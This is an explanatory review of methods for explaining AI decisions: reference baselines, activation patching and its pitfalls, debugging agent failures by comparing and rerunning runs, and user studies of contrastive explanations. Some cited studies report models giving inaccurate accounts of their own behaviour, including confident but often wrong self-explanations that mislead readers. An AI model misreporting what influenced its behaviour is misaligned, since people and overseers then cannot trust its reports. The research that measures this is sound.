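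The same thing happens in real models. *MambaLIFT* (2026) compared several reference images for an image classifier, including a flat average colour and random noise. All of them satisfied completeness, but they produced substantially different maps of which pixels mattered.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested a variant of a popular method that adds up a model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a reference image to the real one. On two image classifiers, reference images in a fixed flat colour gave much the same results as the usual black image, but noise images did not. One type of noise reduced the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the actual object by three quarters on one classifier and left it largely unchanged on the other, so a reference that works for one model may fail on another.

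In lending, the choice of reference group can change the main reason an applicant is given for a refusal. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) simulated credit decisions and explained each refusal by comparing the applicant with people who had passed. The first reference set came from a band of passing scores, and the second contained the people in that band whom the model's decision trees handled most like the applicant. Switching to the second set changed the leading reason for 32% of the declined applicants, most often from missed payments to revolving credit such as card debt. The paper treats the choice between the two sets as a matter of policy, which seems right, because comparing applicants with people who passed answers a different question from comparing them with similar people who passed.

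For language models, *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses a stranger reference, the marker that signals the end of a text. It compares each selected word of a prompt with this marker, so a high score means that the output would change if the marker replaced the word. Replacing "angry" with "polite" in a customer's message might have a quite different effect.

### Patching an activation, step by step

A prompt has no ready-made scales like income and debt to search along, so with language models the experimenter usually decides what to change. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) compares a model's answers to changed prompts to find out whether a suggestion in a prompt influenced the answer. An answer that matches the suggestion is not enough evidence, since the model might have given it anyway. Training on the results of these comparisons taught models to report the influence themselves, with errors in about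 one response in six. A model trained instead to acknowledge influence in its written reasoning did no better than chance at reporting it in its final answer.

Changing the prompt can show that a suggestion mattered but not where in the network it had its effect. Activation patching is the standard tool for finding out. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The experiment has four steps:

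1. Run this clean prompt and store the activations. Suppose the logit for "Mary" is 3 higher than the logit for "John".
2. Change the second "John" to "Mary" and run the changed prompt. "John" is now the right answer, and the gap is −3.
3. Run the changed prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the stored one from the clean run.
4. Measure the gap again. Suppose it is now 0.

The result is the share of the original gap that the patch restored:

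$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{changed}}{\text{clean}-\text{changed}}=\frac{0-(-3)}{3-(-3)}=\frac{1}{2}$$

A share of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a share of 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. In this case, the model's odds went from about 20 to 1 in favour of "John" to even. Researchers repeat the last two steps for many parts of the network, often attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

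If copying activations from one place closes half the gap, that doesn't mean half of the relevant information is there. Shares from different places need not add up to 1. Each layer of a typical model computes its activations from the layer before, so copying all of any one layer's activations closes the whole gap. Copying only some of a layer's activations gives more informative results.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the technique has many subtleties, both in applying it and in interpreting its results. For example, the direction of copying matters. If either of two heads could supply "Mary" alone, copying one of them from the clean run into the changed run restores the answer, but copying it from the changed run into the clean run has no effect. If the model needs both heads, the first copy doesn't restore the answer, but the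 second disrupts it. Patching in both directions helps to expose such cases. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) does this with models that judge whether a prompt and image are safe, copying states from safe runs into unsafe ones and back, at strengths from a quarter to full replacement.

### How the set-up changes the result

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of changing the input. One swaps a key word for a similar one, as in the example above. The other adds heavy random noise to the numbers that represent the word as it enters the model.

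Choosing between noise and swapped words can change the conclusion. An influential earlier study used noise to argue that models recall facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, mainly in their early-to-middle layers. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on GPT-2 XL with noise, they saw a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped words the peak almost vanished, and across their settings the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They don't claim that noise always exaggerates, since the swap gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks.

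Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism it is meant to test. In the Mary-and-John task, previous work had found an early attention head that helps by signalling that a name has appeared twice. With noise added, this head seemed to harm the model's performance. They checked what the head was attending to and found that its usual behaviour had largely disappeared, probably because noise affects early layers most. Swapping a word instead leaves an ordinary sentence that the model can process normally.

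The results also depend on the measure. Some studies report the change in the probability of the right answer instead of the change in the logit gap. If "Mary" and "John" shared all the probability, a gap of −3 would give "Mary" about 5%. A component that raised the gap by 1 would add about seven percentage points, while one that lowered it by 1 would subtract only about three. Components that push against the right answer are therefore easy to miss when using probability. In GPT-2 small, patching with swapped words identified only one of two such heads when the effect was measured by probability, but both when it was measured by the logit gap. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words and using the logit gap. Even with that combination, they found only one of the three heads known to copy the right name to the output, so a component that patching misses may still matter.

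Recent studies have had to adapt this method. The logit gap compares two tokens, but an answer such as "1,250" can take several, so *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models read bar charts, scores whole answers. The two prompts must also have the same number of tokens for their activations to line up position by position, and *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) discards examples where the lengths differ. Adding "I have the receipt" to a refund request would shift every later token, so the other prompt would need a filler sentence of equal length.

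The network can also distort the result, because later components may partly make up for the loss when an experimenter disables an earlier one. Researchers call this self-repair or the hydra effect. Suppose a head normally adds 2 to the gap between "Mary" and "John". If later heads add an extra 1.5 when that head is removed, its measured effect will be only 0.5. This correctly measures the effect of removing the head, but understates what the head does in a normal run.

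### Copying only part of an activation

An activation contains far more than the name of the person who gets the drink, so researchers often try to copy only the part that carries one concept. Distributed alignment search, a widely used method, learns which direction in the activation to copy by adjusting a candidate direction until the patch produces the answer the experimenter wants.

In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that a patch of this kind can succeed through a dormant pathway, a route through the network that the model doesn't use on normal inputs. To see how, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first records the right name, 1 for Mary and −1 for John, but no later layer uses it. The second would push the output towards "Mary" if it rose, but it is 0 on every normal prompt. Copying the whole activation from the clean run changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the output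 stays the same.

Suppose a researcher now copies only the part that lies along the diagonal between the two numbers. The clean and changed activations differ by (2, 0), and the diagonal part of that difference is (1, 1). The patched activation is (0, 1). The second number has risen for the first time, and the output moves towards "Mary". The researcher would conclude that the model represents the name along the diagonal, although the model never uses that direction to represent it.

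In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They argued that Makelov and colleagues saw illusions in practice because of how they had trained and evaluated their patches.

The dispute was hard to settle because nobody knows which pathways a real model uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, and disabling them shows which patches relied on them. On a task where the model must choose "he" or "she", 81–100% of the successful patches found by distributed alignment search got most of their effect from the planted pathways, excluding one type of pathway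 that is harder to exploit. On a grammar task, the share ranged from under 1% in some GPT-2 tests to 76% in some tests of the largest model.

Planted pathways show that the search will use a shortcut if one exists, but not how often shortcuts exist, so Liu and Chen also checked unmodified models. They found no sign that copying whole activations relied on abnormal activity later in the network, and ordinary distributed alignment search showed signs of it in at most 0.8% of successes. The exception was a search barred from using the most obvious directions, for which about 30% of successes on the grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. However, the check caught at most 2.6% of planted cases in which every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal, compared with 80–94% of those in which individual units left that range.

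Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why a learned part of an activation so often has a larger effect than the whole. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the two-number example, the diagonal part raises the second number by 1 and the remaining part, (1, −1), lowers it by 1, so the whole leaves it unchanged.

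Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this just before the model's output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. On film reviews, a single direction learned by the usual training moved one small model's answer three times as far as replacing the prompt did. The usual training rewards a bigger effect without limit. When they trained the same method to match the effect of the full replacement instead, it came close across 14 models. Most of the excess therefore comes from the training objective, which supports Wu and colleagues' argument about training. But the practical warning from Makelov and colleagues still holds, because deeper in the network the usual training produced effects even where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

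Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a remedy that takes little extra work, which is to copy the whole activation at the same place and report that effect beside the learned one. Liu and Chen had some success with a different remedy, a penalty for pushing later layers into unusual states. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. It largely failed when the search could not use the genuine directions, and at least 92% of the remaining successes then still relied on planted pathways.

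Other precautions apply to any patch, and *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) is a good example of current practice. It used 128 questions to choose where to patch and tested the choice on 512 others, which guarded against a choice that worked only by chance on the first set. It patched in both directions and compared each patch with a random change of the same size. It also replaced activations with themselves to measure the noise floor.

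### From one pair of inputs to a wider claim

A sound patching experiment shows that, in one model, an activation carries a difference between two particular prompts and that this difference changes the answer. A claim about how the model handles such prompts in general needs many pairs. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts in the Mary-and-John task, and *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for non-experts, notes that researchers normally vary the layer, the position and the prompts. A result averaged over sentences from one template may still not hold for the way real customers write.

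Because the model stays fixed, neither method can show what in its training made it respond as it does. The bank's applicant can learn from the experiment that she would have been approved with less debt, but not why the model weights debt so heavily or whether last year's model would also have refused her. Answering those questions requires comparing models.

Agents are harder still, because a change at one step alters what they see at the next. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied web agents that sometimes try to use page elements that don't exist. To get a failed run to pair with the original, the researchers removed the action an agent had chosen at the first step and ran the agent again. Only 38% of these changes made the agent invent an element. One step later, the agent chose the same action in both runs in only 28% of pairs, and the word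 overlap between the pages it had reached had fallen to 0.52, where 1 means identical wording. Activations from two such runs no longer correspond, so copying them from one run into the other has no clear meaning. For a refund agent, patching could help explain its first decision, but probably not a decision it makes after looking up different orders in the two runs.

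## Comparing a failed run with a successful one

When two runs of an agent have diverged too far for their activations to be matched, an investigator can still compare what the agent did in each. Programmers automated this kind of comparison long before AI agents existed, for programs that worked in one run and crashed in another.

### Halving the difference between two program states

A running program keeps its data in memory as variables, each with a value. Zeller (2002), in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, paused a passing run and a failing run at the same point, listed the variables whose values differed, and searched the list for the cause of the failure. The search algorithm is known as delta debugging. Suppose eight variables differ and one is responsible:

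1. Copy four of the failing run's values into the paused passing run and let it continue. If it now fails, the culprit is among those four. If it still passes, the culprit is among the other four.
2. Copy two of the four remaining suspects and test again.
3. Copy one of the last two. The result identifies the culprit.

Each test halves the number of suspects, so *n* differences take about log₂ *n* tests, or ten for 1,000 differences.

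Zeller's main example was a crash in GCC, a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. GCC crashed on a short piece of code but worked without the characters "+1.0". Zeller compared GCC's memory in the two runs and found that 871 items differed partway through. The search for the cause took 44 tests, though ten would have been enough if each test had ruled out half of the remaining differences.

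The search took longer because copying values between runs can create a mixed state that could never occur in a real run. The first test copied 436 values at once, and GCC neither finished normally nor crashed as it had originally, but stopped with an error message about inconsistent data. Delta debugging treats such a result as unresolved and tries smaller groups. Zeller also counted a crash as the original failure only if it occurred at the same place in GCC's code, after the same chain of calls. If nearly every test were unresolved, 871 items could take more than 750,000 tests, though Zeller reports that this worst case never occurs in practice.

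The search ended at a single item, which represented the addition in GCC's internal tree. Just before the crash, 1,224 items differed between the two runs, and 15 tests narrowed them down to one link that made the tree loop back on itself.

However, the difference that triggers a failure may not be the fault. "+1.0" is legal code. The fault was in a few lines of GCC that rearranged a multiplication and reused one copy of a term where they needed two. Both runs used the same version of GCC, so comparing their variables could not identify those lines. Zeller calls a cause like "+1.0" an accomplice. The age of the refused order is also an accomplice when the real error is a typing mistake in the refund policy.

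Getting from a contributing cause to the fault itself took human judgement. GCC should have produced the added item but not the loop, so the fault had to lie between those two moments. A few more comparisons narrowed it down to seven lines of code. Cleve and Zeller later automated more of this in *Locating Causes of Program Failures* by searching for the moments when a new variable starts to cause the failure.

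### Working backwards through a recording

Ko and Myers first built the Whyline, a debugging tool, in 2004 for Alice, a simple programming environment. The programmer asks a "why did" or "why didn't" question, such as why a button didn't turn red, and the tool works backwards through the recorded run and the code to find the events responsible. For a "why didn't" question, the later version for Java looks for the reason the program never reached the relevant line. The question has a foil, but the tool doesn't need a second run to answer it.

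In tests with Alice, the Whyline cut debugging time by nearly a factor of eight. Ko and Myers (2008) then tested the Java version on one task, and novices with the tool were twice as fast as experts without it. In a later experiment, Ko and Myers asked participants to investigate two real bug reports from an open-source project. Those with the Whyline succeeded about three times as often, and worked about twice as fast, as those with a breakpoint debugger, which pauses a program at chosen lines. The last result is probably the best guide to ordinary programming, since Alice's language was extremely simple. None of these experiments compared the Whyline with delta debugging.

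The Whyline can trace causes because each line of a program specifies which values it uses. A language model's next token can depend on anything in the text so far, so tracing a refusal backwards in the same way would lead to the entire conversation, and someone would still have to judge which part mattered.

### How well models find the error in a log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together on research questions. An algorithm designed most of the systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other logs come from a hand-designed system and have up to 130 steps.

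The judge has to name the agent responsible and the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This definition depends on what would have happened if the step had been corrected, but the three experts who labelled the logs applied it by reading them. Labelling took them 84 hours, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

The researchers tried three methods with GPT-4o. In the first, they gave it the whole log. In the second, they showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake. In the third, they asked it which half of the log contained the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. The third method resembles delta debugging, but relies on the model's guesses instead of running tests.

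Later work has improved on these results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, trained a small model for this task, and *FALAT* (2026) searches a log by following the dependencies between steps. The table gives accuracy when the judge doesn't know the right answer to the original question.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
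| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-4o, halving | 30% | 17% | 36% | 7% |
| AgenTracer | 64% | 37% | 64% | 21% |
| *FALAT* | 68% | 46% | 73% | 29% |

On the short logs, all three original methods were worse than guessing at finding the step. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports one of the best results of 2026, with 72.3% accuracy for the agent and 50.0% for the step, after filtering out log entries that are unlikely to matter. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had software check each step against explicit constraints before a judge decided. On a new set of 170 failures, this improved step accuracy by an average of 75% over earlier work.

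High scores on some benchmarks may also reflect how the benchmarks were built. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always naming the last step as the error was right 88% of the time on one set of customer-service runs and 96% on another. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one set of runs with inserted errors, no reasoning followed the faulty step, so picking the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

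More basically, the labelled step may not have caused the failure. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had four leading models mark the first mistake in failed coding runs, then restarted the agents from different points in each run to estimate the chance of success from each one. For 66% of the labels, the chance of success did not drop at the marked step. The agent may have been able to recover from that mistake, or may already have had little chance of success. The newest judge models also found mistakes in 18 of 20 successful runs, so a visible mistake is weak evidence of what made a run fail.

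### Adding a successful run

A judge that sees a successful run alongside the failed one could in principle ignore mistakes that appear in both. *AgentFixer* (2026) is one of the few studies to compare this approach directly with reading a single log, using the same failures. It used 26 pairs of runs from 13 tasks that at least one of three models had solved and at least one had failed. One tool had GPT-4o diagnose the failure from the failed run alone, and the other gave it both runs. The comparison tool gave the better diagnosis in 12 of the 26 pairs (46%).

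This only modestly supports comparison. The sample is small, and the two runs in each pair came from different models, so many of the differences between the runs may have been unrelated to the failure. The tool also couldn't check whether a difference mattered, because it didn't rerun anything.

Other methods choose the differences more systematically. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lines up a failed run with successful ones and looks for the first action that contradicts them. But if there are several ways to complete a task, the first divergence may be harmless. The level of detail matters too. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) found that a coding agent's choice of files was too coarse to explain why it failed, while its choice of functions within them was more informative.

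### Changing one step and running again

To find out whether a step mattered, one can correct it and let the agent continue. AgenTracer used this method to label its training data. A model that knew the right answer went through each failed run step by step, proposing a small correction, and the system reran everything after it. The first step whose correction led to success was labelled the decisive error. AgenTracer also corrupted single steps in successful runs to see whether the runs then failed. The two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled runs.

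The algorithm's weakness is that it tries each correction only once, so a useless correction can appear to work because the agent succeeded by luck on the retry. If an agent has a 20% chance of success on any retry and the system tests ten useless corrections, the chance that at least one appears to work is 89%. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses this by resampling a step from the same model and comparing the whole distribution of outcomes, but its developer validated it only on synthetic examples.

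Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured luck with a placebo. Their agents do back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as calculating refunds for late deliveries. A second model reads a failed run, then picks one step and a replacement action. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times with the new action and five times with the original one, and computes

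$$\text{causal repair}=\frac{\text{successes with new action}}{5}-\frac{\text{successes with original action}}{5}$$

In one run, the agent failed to send a customer a correct email about compensation. Seven of the 13 models tested replaced the email at step 43. The agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with one out of five when it repeated its original action, so this correction scored 80 points. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent never succeeded with the new amount but succeeded three times out of five with the original, so that correction scored −60.

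The placebo was necessary because agents succeeded 27.7% of the time when the researchers restarted failed runs at a random step and changed nothing. This happened even though they had selected 62 failures that rarely turned into successes when restarted at an early checkpoint. The highest-scoring of the 13 models, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points, and five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. The differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably.

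The results also show that a model can often agree with others on a label without being among the best at repairing runs. GPT-6 Astra chose the step most popular with the other models more often than any other model did, but came eighth on causal repair. Canale and Soulis point out that the score rewards an effective intervention, which may not be at the earliest cause. For example, a correct refund at step 40 might rescue a run that went wrong at step 12, when the agent read an outdated policy.

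Five reruns are enough to estimate an average over many failures, but not to judge a single failure. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time whatever happens at a given step, a useless change to that step will appear to raise the success rate by 40 points or more about one time in six. More reruns would help, but *TrajAudit* (2026) puts the average cost of rerunning a coding task at nearly a dollar. The failed runs in ReplayRCA averaged 66 steps, so testing a change at every step, with five reruns and five placebos each, would take 660 reruns per failure.

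### Restoring the world as well as the record

Rerunning a task from the middle also requires restoring everything outside the model to its state at that point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how easily this can fail. They saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored several copies of each. The environment's tools failed at random, and a fixed script replaced the model to remove the model's randomness.

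The restored copies of each state always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not record how far the software had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that position too, the differences disappeared. They would have missed the problem if they had compared the copies only with one another, or had looked only at final results, which were the same in every case.

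Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to rerun the unedited case, compare it with the original run and report how often the two agree. None of the rerun methods they review includes this check. ReplayRCA has a partial safeguard, as its software continues only if every observation up to the chosen step exactly matches the original. This is practical because the shop is a simulation with no randomness of its own. Exact repetition may be impossible with models that run on a provider's servers, and investigators then have to compare success rates over repeated runs. One study described by Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested agents that summarise their own history, using three to five runs with the new summary and the same number without it.

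Editing the record of a run without changing the world to match can produce the agent equivalent of Zeller's mixed states. Suppose a refund agent pays the wrong customer at step 12. If an investigator removes the payment from the log but not from the bank account, the agent continues from a situation that could never have arisen. The state of the world alone can greatly affect how well an agent does. In one study, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the software, but 36.5% when they started from the results of their own earlier work.

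## Experiments with people who receive contrastive explanations

An explanation may correctly identify the difference that mattered and still not help the person who receives it. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving them to people and recording what those people say or do afterwards. Their studies use at least six measures, shown here for the refund agent.

| Measure | What the researcher records |
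|---|---|
| Preference | Which of two explanations a customer would rather have |
| Felt understanding | Whether the customer says they understand the refusal |
| Trust | Whether the customer says they trust the agent, or chooses to let it decide |
| Predicting the system | Whether the customer can say what the agent would do with a different order |
| Joint decisions | Whether a clerk who sees the agent's advice decides more cases correctly |
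| Lasting skill | Whether the clerk later decides better without the agent |

Preference, felt understanding and trust depend on the impression an explanation makes, and people usually can't check whether the explanation is correct. They will probably give a short answer good ratings if it addresses what they were wondering about, even if it is wrong. The other measures compare what people do with an external standard, such as the agent's actual output or the right decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) similarly separates how understandable an explanation appears, whether it helps someone reach a goal, and whether it reflects how the model really works. Sun warns that a readable and persuasive explanation can misrepresent how the model works and give people unjustified confidence.

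Even an accurate contrast may not help people predict the system, because it covers only one case and can leave out other factors that affect the result, as the bank's advice to cut a debt can.

Joint decisions can also improve just because people trust the agent more. Suppose a clerk working alone gets 30% of cases right and the agent gets 70% right. If the clerk follows the agent in a random half of cases, they get 50% right. If a pleasing explanation persuades the clerk to follow the agent in a random 80% of cases, they get 62% right without understanding anything more. If the agent were less accurate than the clerk, the same increase in trust would make the decisions worse.

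### How two systems compute a contrastive answer

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses actions by explicit rules, using its goals and its beliefs about the situation. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) extended an earlier method for explaining such agents so that it could answer contrastive questions. The agent's options form a tree in which each goal branches into steps or alternatives. In his example, an agent wants coffee and can get it from the kitchen with a staff card, from the office of a colleague, Ann, or from a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen.

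If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the full answer has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If someone asks why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two parts remain: it had its own card, and it preferred to use it. The program removes the rest in three steps:

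1. It finds the point in the tree where the paths to the fact and the foil separate, which here is the choice between the two cards.
2. It drops goals and conditions from higher up the tree, since they apply to both actions.
3. It drops the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that the questioner would have asked about those actions if they had been surprising.

How much this shortens the answer depends on the foil. If the foil were "going to the shop", the same rules would keep all six parts, because the paths to the kitchen and the shop separate at the top of the tree. The answer would include Ann's absence, which doesn't help explain why the agent chose the kitchen over the shop. If the questioner names no foil, the program combines the answers for every possible foil, which in this case also gives all six parts.

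Contrastive answers can still be much shorter than full ones. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared the two kinds of answer for each action. Once the full answer had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive answer stopped growing.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that also predicts the foil. Its users choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. One of these is Natalie, who is 62, does little exercise, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor and group activities. The system works in four steps:

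1. A formula scores how well each exercise suits Natalie's fitness, goals and preferences. With weights learned from an exercise expert's rankings, it picks pilates, which is the fact.
2. With weights learned from the choices of ordinary people, the same formula picks resistance training as the likeliest other answer, which is the foil.
3. The system compares the two exercises on each point, using the expert's weights.
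4. A language model, GPT-4, turns the differences into prose and adds any common knowledge the reader needs.

The comparison in the third step is

$$\Delta = w \circ g(x, y_{\text{fact}}) - w \circ g(x, y_{\text{foil}})$$

Here *g* lists how well exercise *y* suits person *x* on each point, *w* lists the expert's weights, and ∘ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Suppose pilates scores 3 for flexibility, 1 for muscle and 1 for being indoors, and resistance training scores 0, 2 and 1. The differences are 3, −1 and 0. The explanation mentions flexibility as a reason for pilates and muscle as a reason for resistance training, and leaves out the indoor setting.

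The full answer for Natalie is that pilates suits her fitness level, builds muscle and flexibility, and takes place indoors in a group. The contrastive answer is that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. Both answers are mainly about exercise, so someone could learn the task from them without learning much about the system. The researchers also simulated the AI and chose its mistakes, so the study can't show whether people learned how a real AI reaches its decisions.

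### What people prefer and trust

Winikoff tested his explanations with an online survey. After removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers, he analysed 104 of 161 responses. Each participant read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones and the third got none.

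Contrastive explanations produced higher trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (*p* = 0.009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (*p* = 0.04). The evidence on felt understanding was much weaker. Contrastive explanations had a significant advantage in only one of the six scenarios (*p* = 0.04), and six independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about a quarter of the time even if there were no real effect. Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail did not differ significantly in any scenario.

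All three groups also chose between the two kinds of explanation for every scenario. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two, and had no clear preference in the other two.

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence. Contrastive explanations may have done better than full ones mainly because they avoided this loss of confidence.

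*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) compares two kinds of answer about smart homes and offices, where fixed rules control devices such as lights and blinds. A causal answer gives the conditions that led to an outcome. Its counterfactual answer gives the smallest change that would have produced the outcome the user expected, favouring changes the user can make. For example, when a room's lights were at 70% brightness, the causal answer was that only one person was in the room. The counterfactual answer was that the lights would have been at 100% if someone had connected a device to the projector.

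Seventeen people, recruited through personal contacts, took part in interviews. In each of six scenes, they ranked the causal answer, the counterfactual answer and no explanation. Neither kind of answer was a clear favourite, and participants generally ranked having no explanation last. They rated the language of the causal answers much higher, at 4.24 out of 5 against 2.94 for the counterfactual ones. For content, the counterfactual answers scored 3.65 and the causal ones 3.53, a difference too small to mean much with 17 people.

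Participants tended to prefer counterfactual answers when they wanted to change the situation and the answer suggested something they could do. They preferred causal answers under time pressure. However, the preference for causal answers was strongest in the two opening scenes, which were urgent or simple, so unfamiliarity with the task may also have contributed. The researchers told participants that every explanation was correct and did not test their understanding.

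### Whether people can predict the system

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested prediction directly. They trained a model to estimate house prices from ten features, such as living area, garden size and year of construction, using synthetic data based on the Dutch market. They randomly assigned 236 online participants to four groups:

- The control group saw the model's estimates without explanations.
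- A second group saw scores for how much each feature contributed to the estimate.
- A third group saw a point counterfactual, which is one altered house that the model would have valued at 50,000 less.
- The last group saw an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values for each feature that would have the same effect.

Participants first valued 20 houses while seeing the model's estimate and any explanation provided. For the next 20 houses, they saw only the features and had to guess both the true price and the model's estimate. None of the explanations made people significantly better at guessing either. The control group also saw the model's estimate after each guess, so its members had plenty of chances to learn how the model behaved. The result therefore shows only that explanations added no measurable benefit to seeing many examples.

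With language models, researchers test whether people can predict the model's answer to a changed question. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. Someone who reads this will expect it to answer that starfish swim too, so if it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader.

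To separate the effect of the explanation from what people could have guessed anyway, researchers ask for predictions with and without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out this design. The predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, first without the explanation and then with it. The benefit of the explanation is

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}$$

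In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used this design with both people and LLM judges. They changed yes-or-no questions, for example from "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" The human part used 50 original questions, each with seven changed versions, and explanations written by GPT-4. They told participants to predict the model's answer rather than give their own.

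People predicted the model's answers more accurately when they had its explanation. The LLM judges improved too, by about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one, which had less room to improve. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer helped no more than explanations written afterwards.

Some of the judges' gains may come from answering more often rather than predicting better. The judges could decline to predict when they thought they had too little information. This is probably why, without an explanation, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time on one set of changed questions, which is worse than guessing.

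*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found less encouraging results with language models as the predictors. It examined explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, where answers are harder to predict than on yes-or-no questions. The original models' explanations did not improve predictions. Models trained to explain themselves made confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour, but these were often wrong. Their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. People might react differently, but false claims of this kind could mislead them too.

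These studies with language models test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a changed case. They don't compare contrastive explanations with full ones, so Hong and Roth's result is stronger evidence that explanations help than that contrast helps.

### Better decisions and better skills

In the first part of the house-price study, participants could see the model's estimate while they made their own. Those shown interval counterfactuals made estimates closer to the true price than the control group's, by about 0.16 standard deviations on the study's transformed scale. The effects of point counterfactuals (about 0.12, *p* = 0.08) and feature scores (about 0.10, *p* = 0.16) were smaller and not statistically significant.

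Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are superior, but the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant. They also treat smaller errors as a sign that people understood the model, though people could also have made smaller errors by copying its estimate more often.

The last part of the study suggests that this may have happened. For each of 30 houses, participants chose whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the AI. People who had seen intervals chose the AI significantly more often than the control group did, while the other two groups did not. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features, because every group then relied heavily on the AI. People generally made larger errors when they made the estimate themselves, so choosing the AI was often sensible. However, the researchers didn't vary the model's accuracy,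 so they could not test whether people would have trusted a bad model just as much.

Buçinca and colleagues measured lasting skill more directly. They recruited 800 people and analysed data from 628. Participants chose exercises for five people without help, then for 14 with or without AI support, and finally for another five without help. The AI was right 71.4% of the time. One group had no AI and another got full explanations. In the contrastive groups, the foil was the answer people would probably give, a random exercise, or the participant's own answer, given before they saw the AI's suggestion.

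| Group | Correct in the main tasks | Followed wrong advice | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | n/a | 32% |
| Full explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 54% | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with own answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |
| Contrast with predicted answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |

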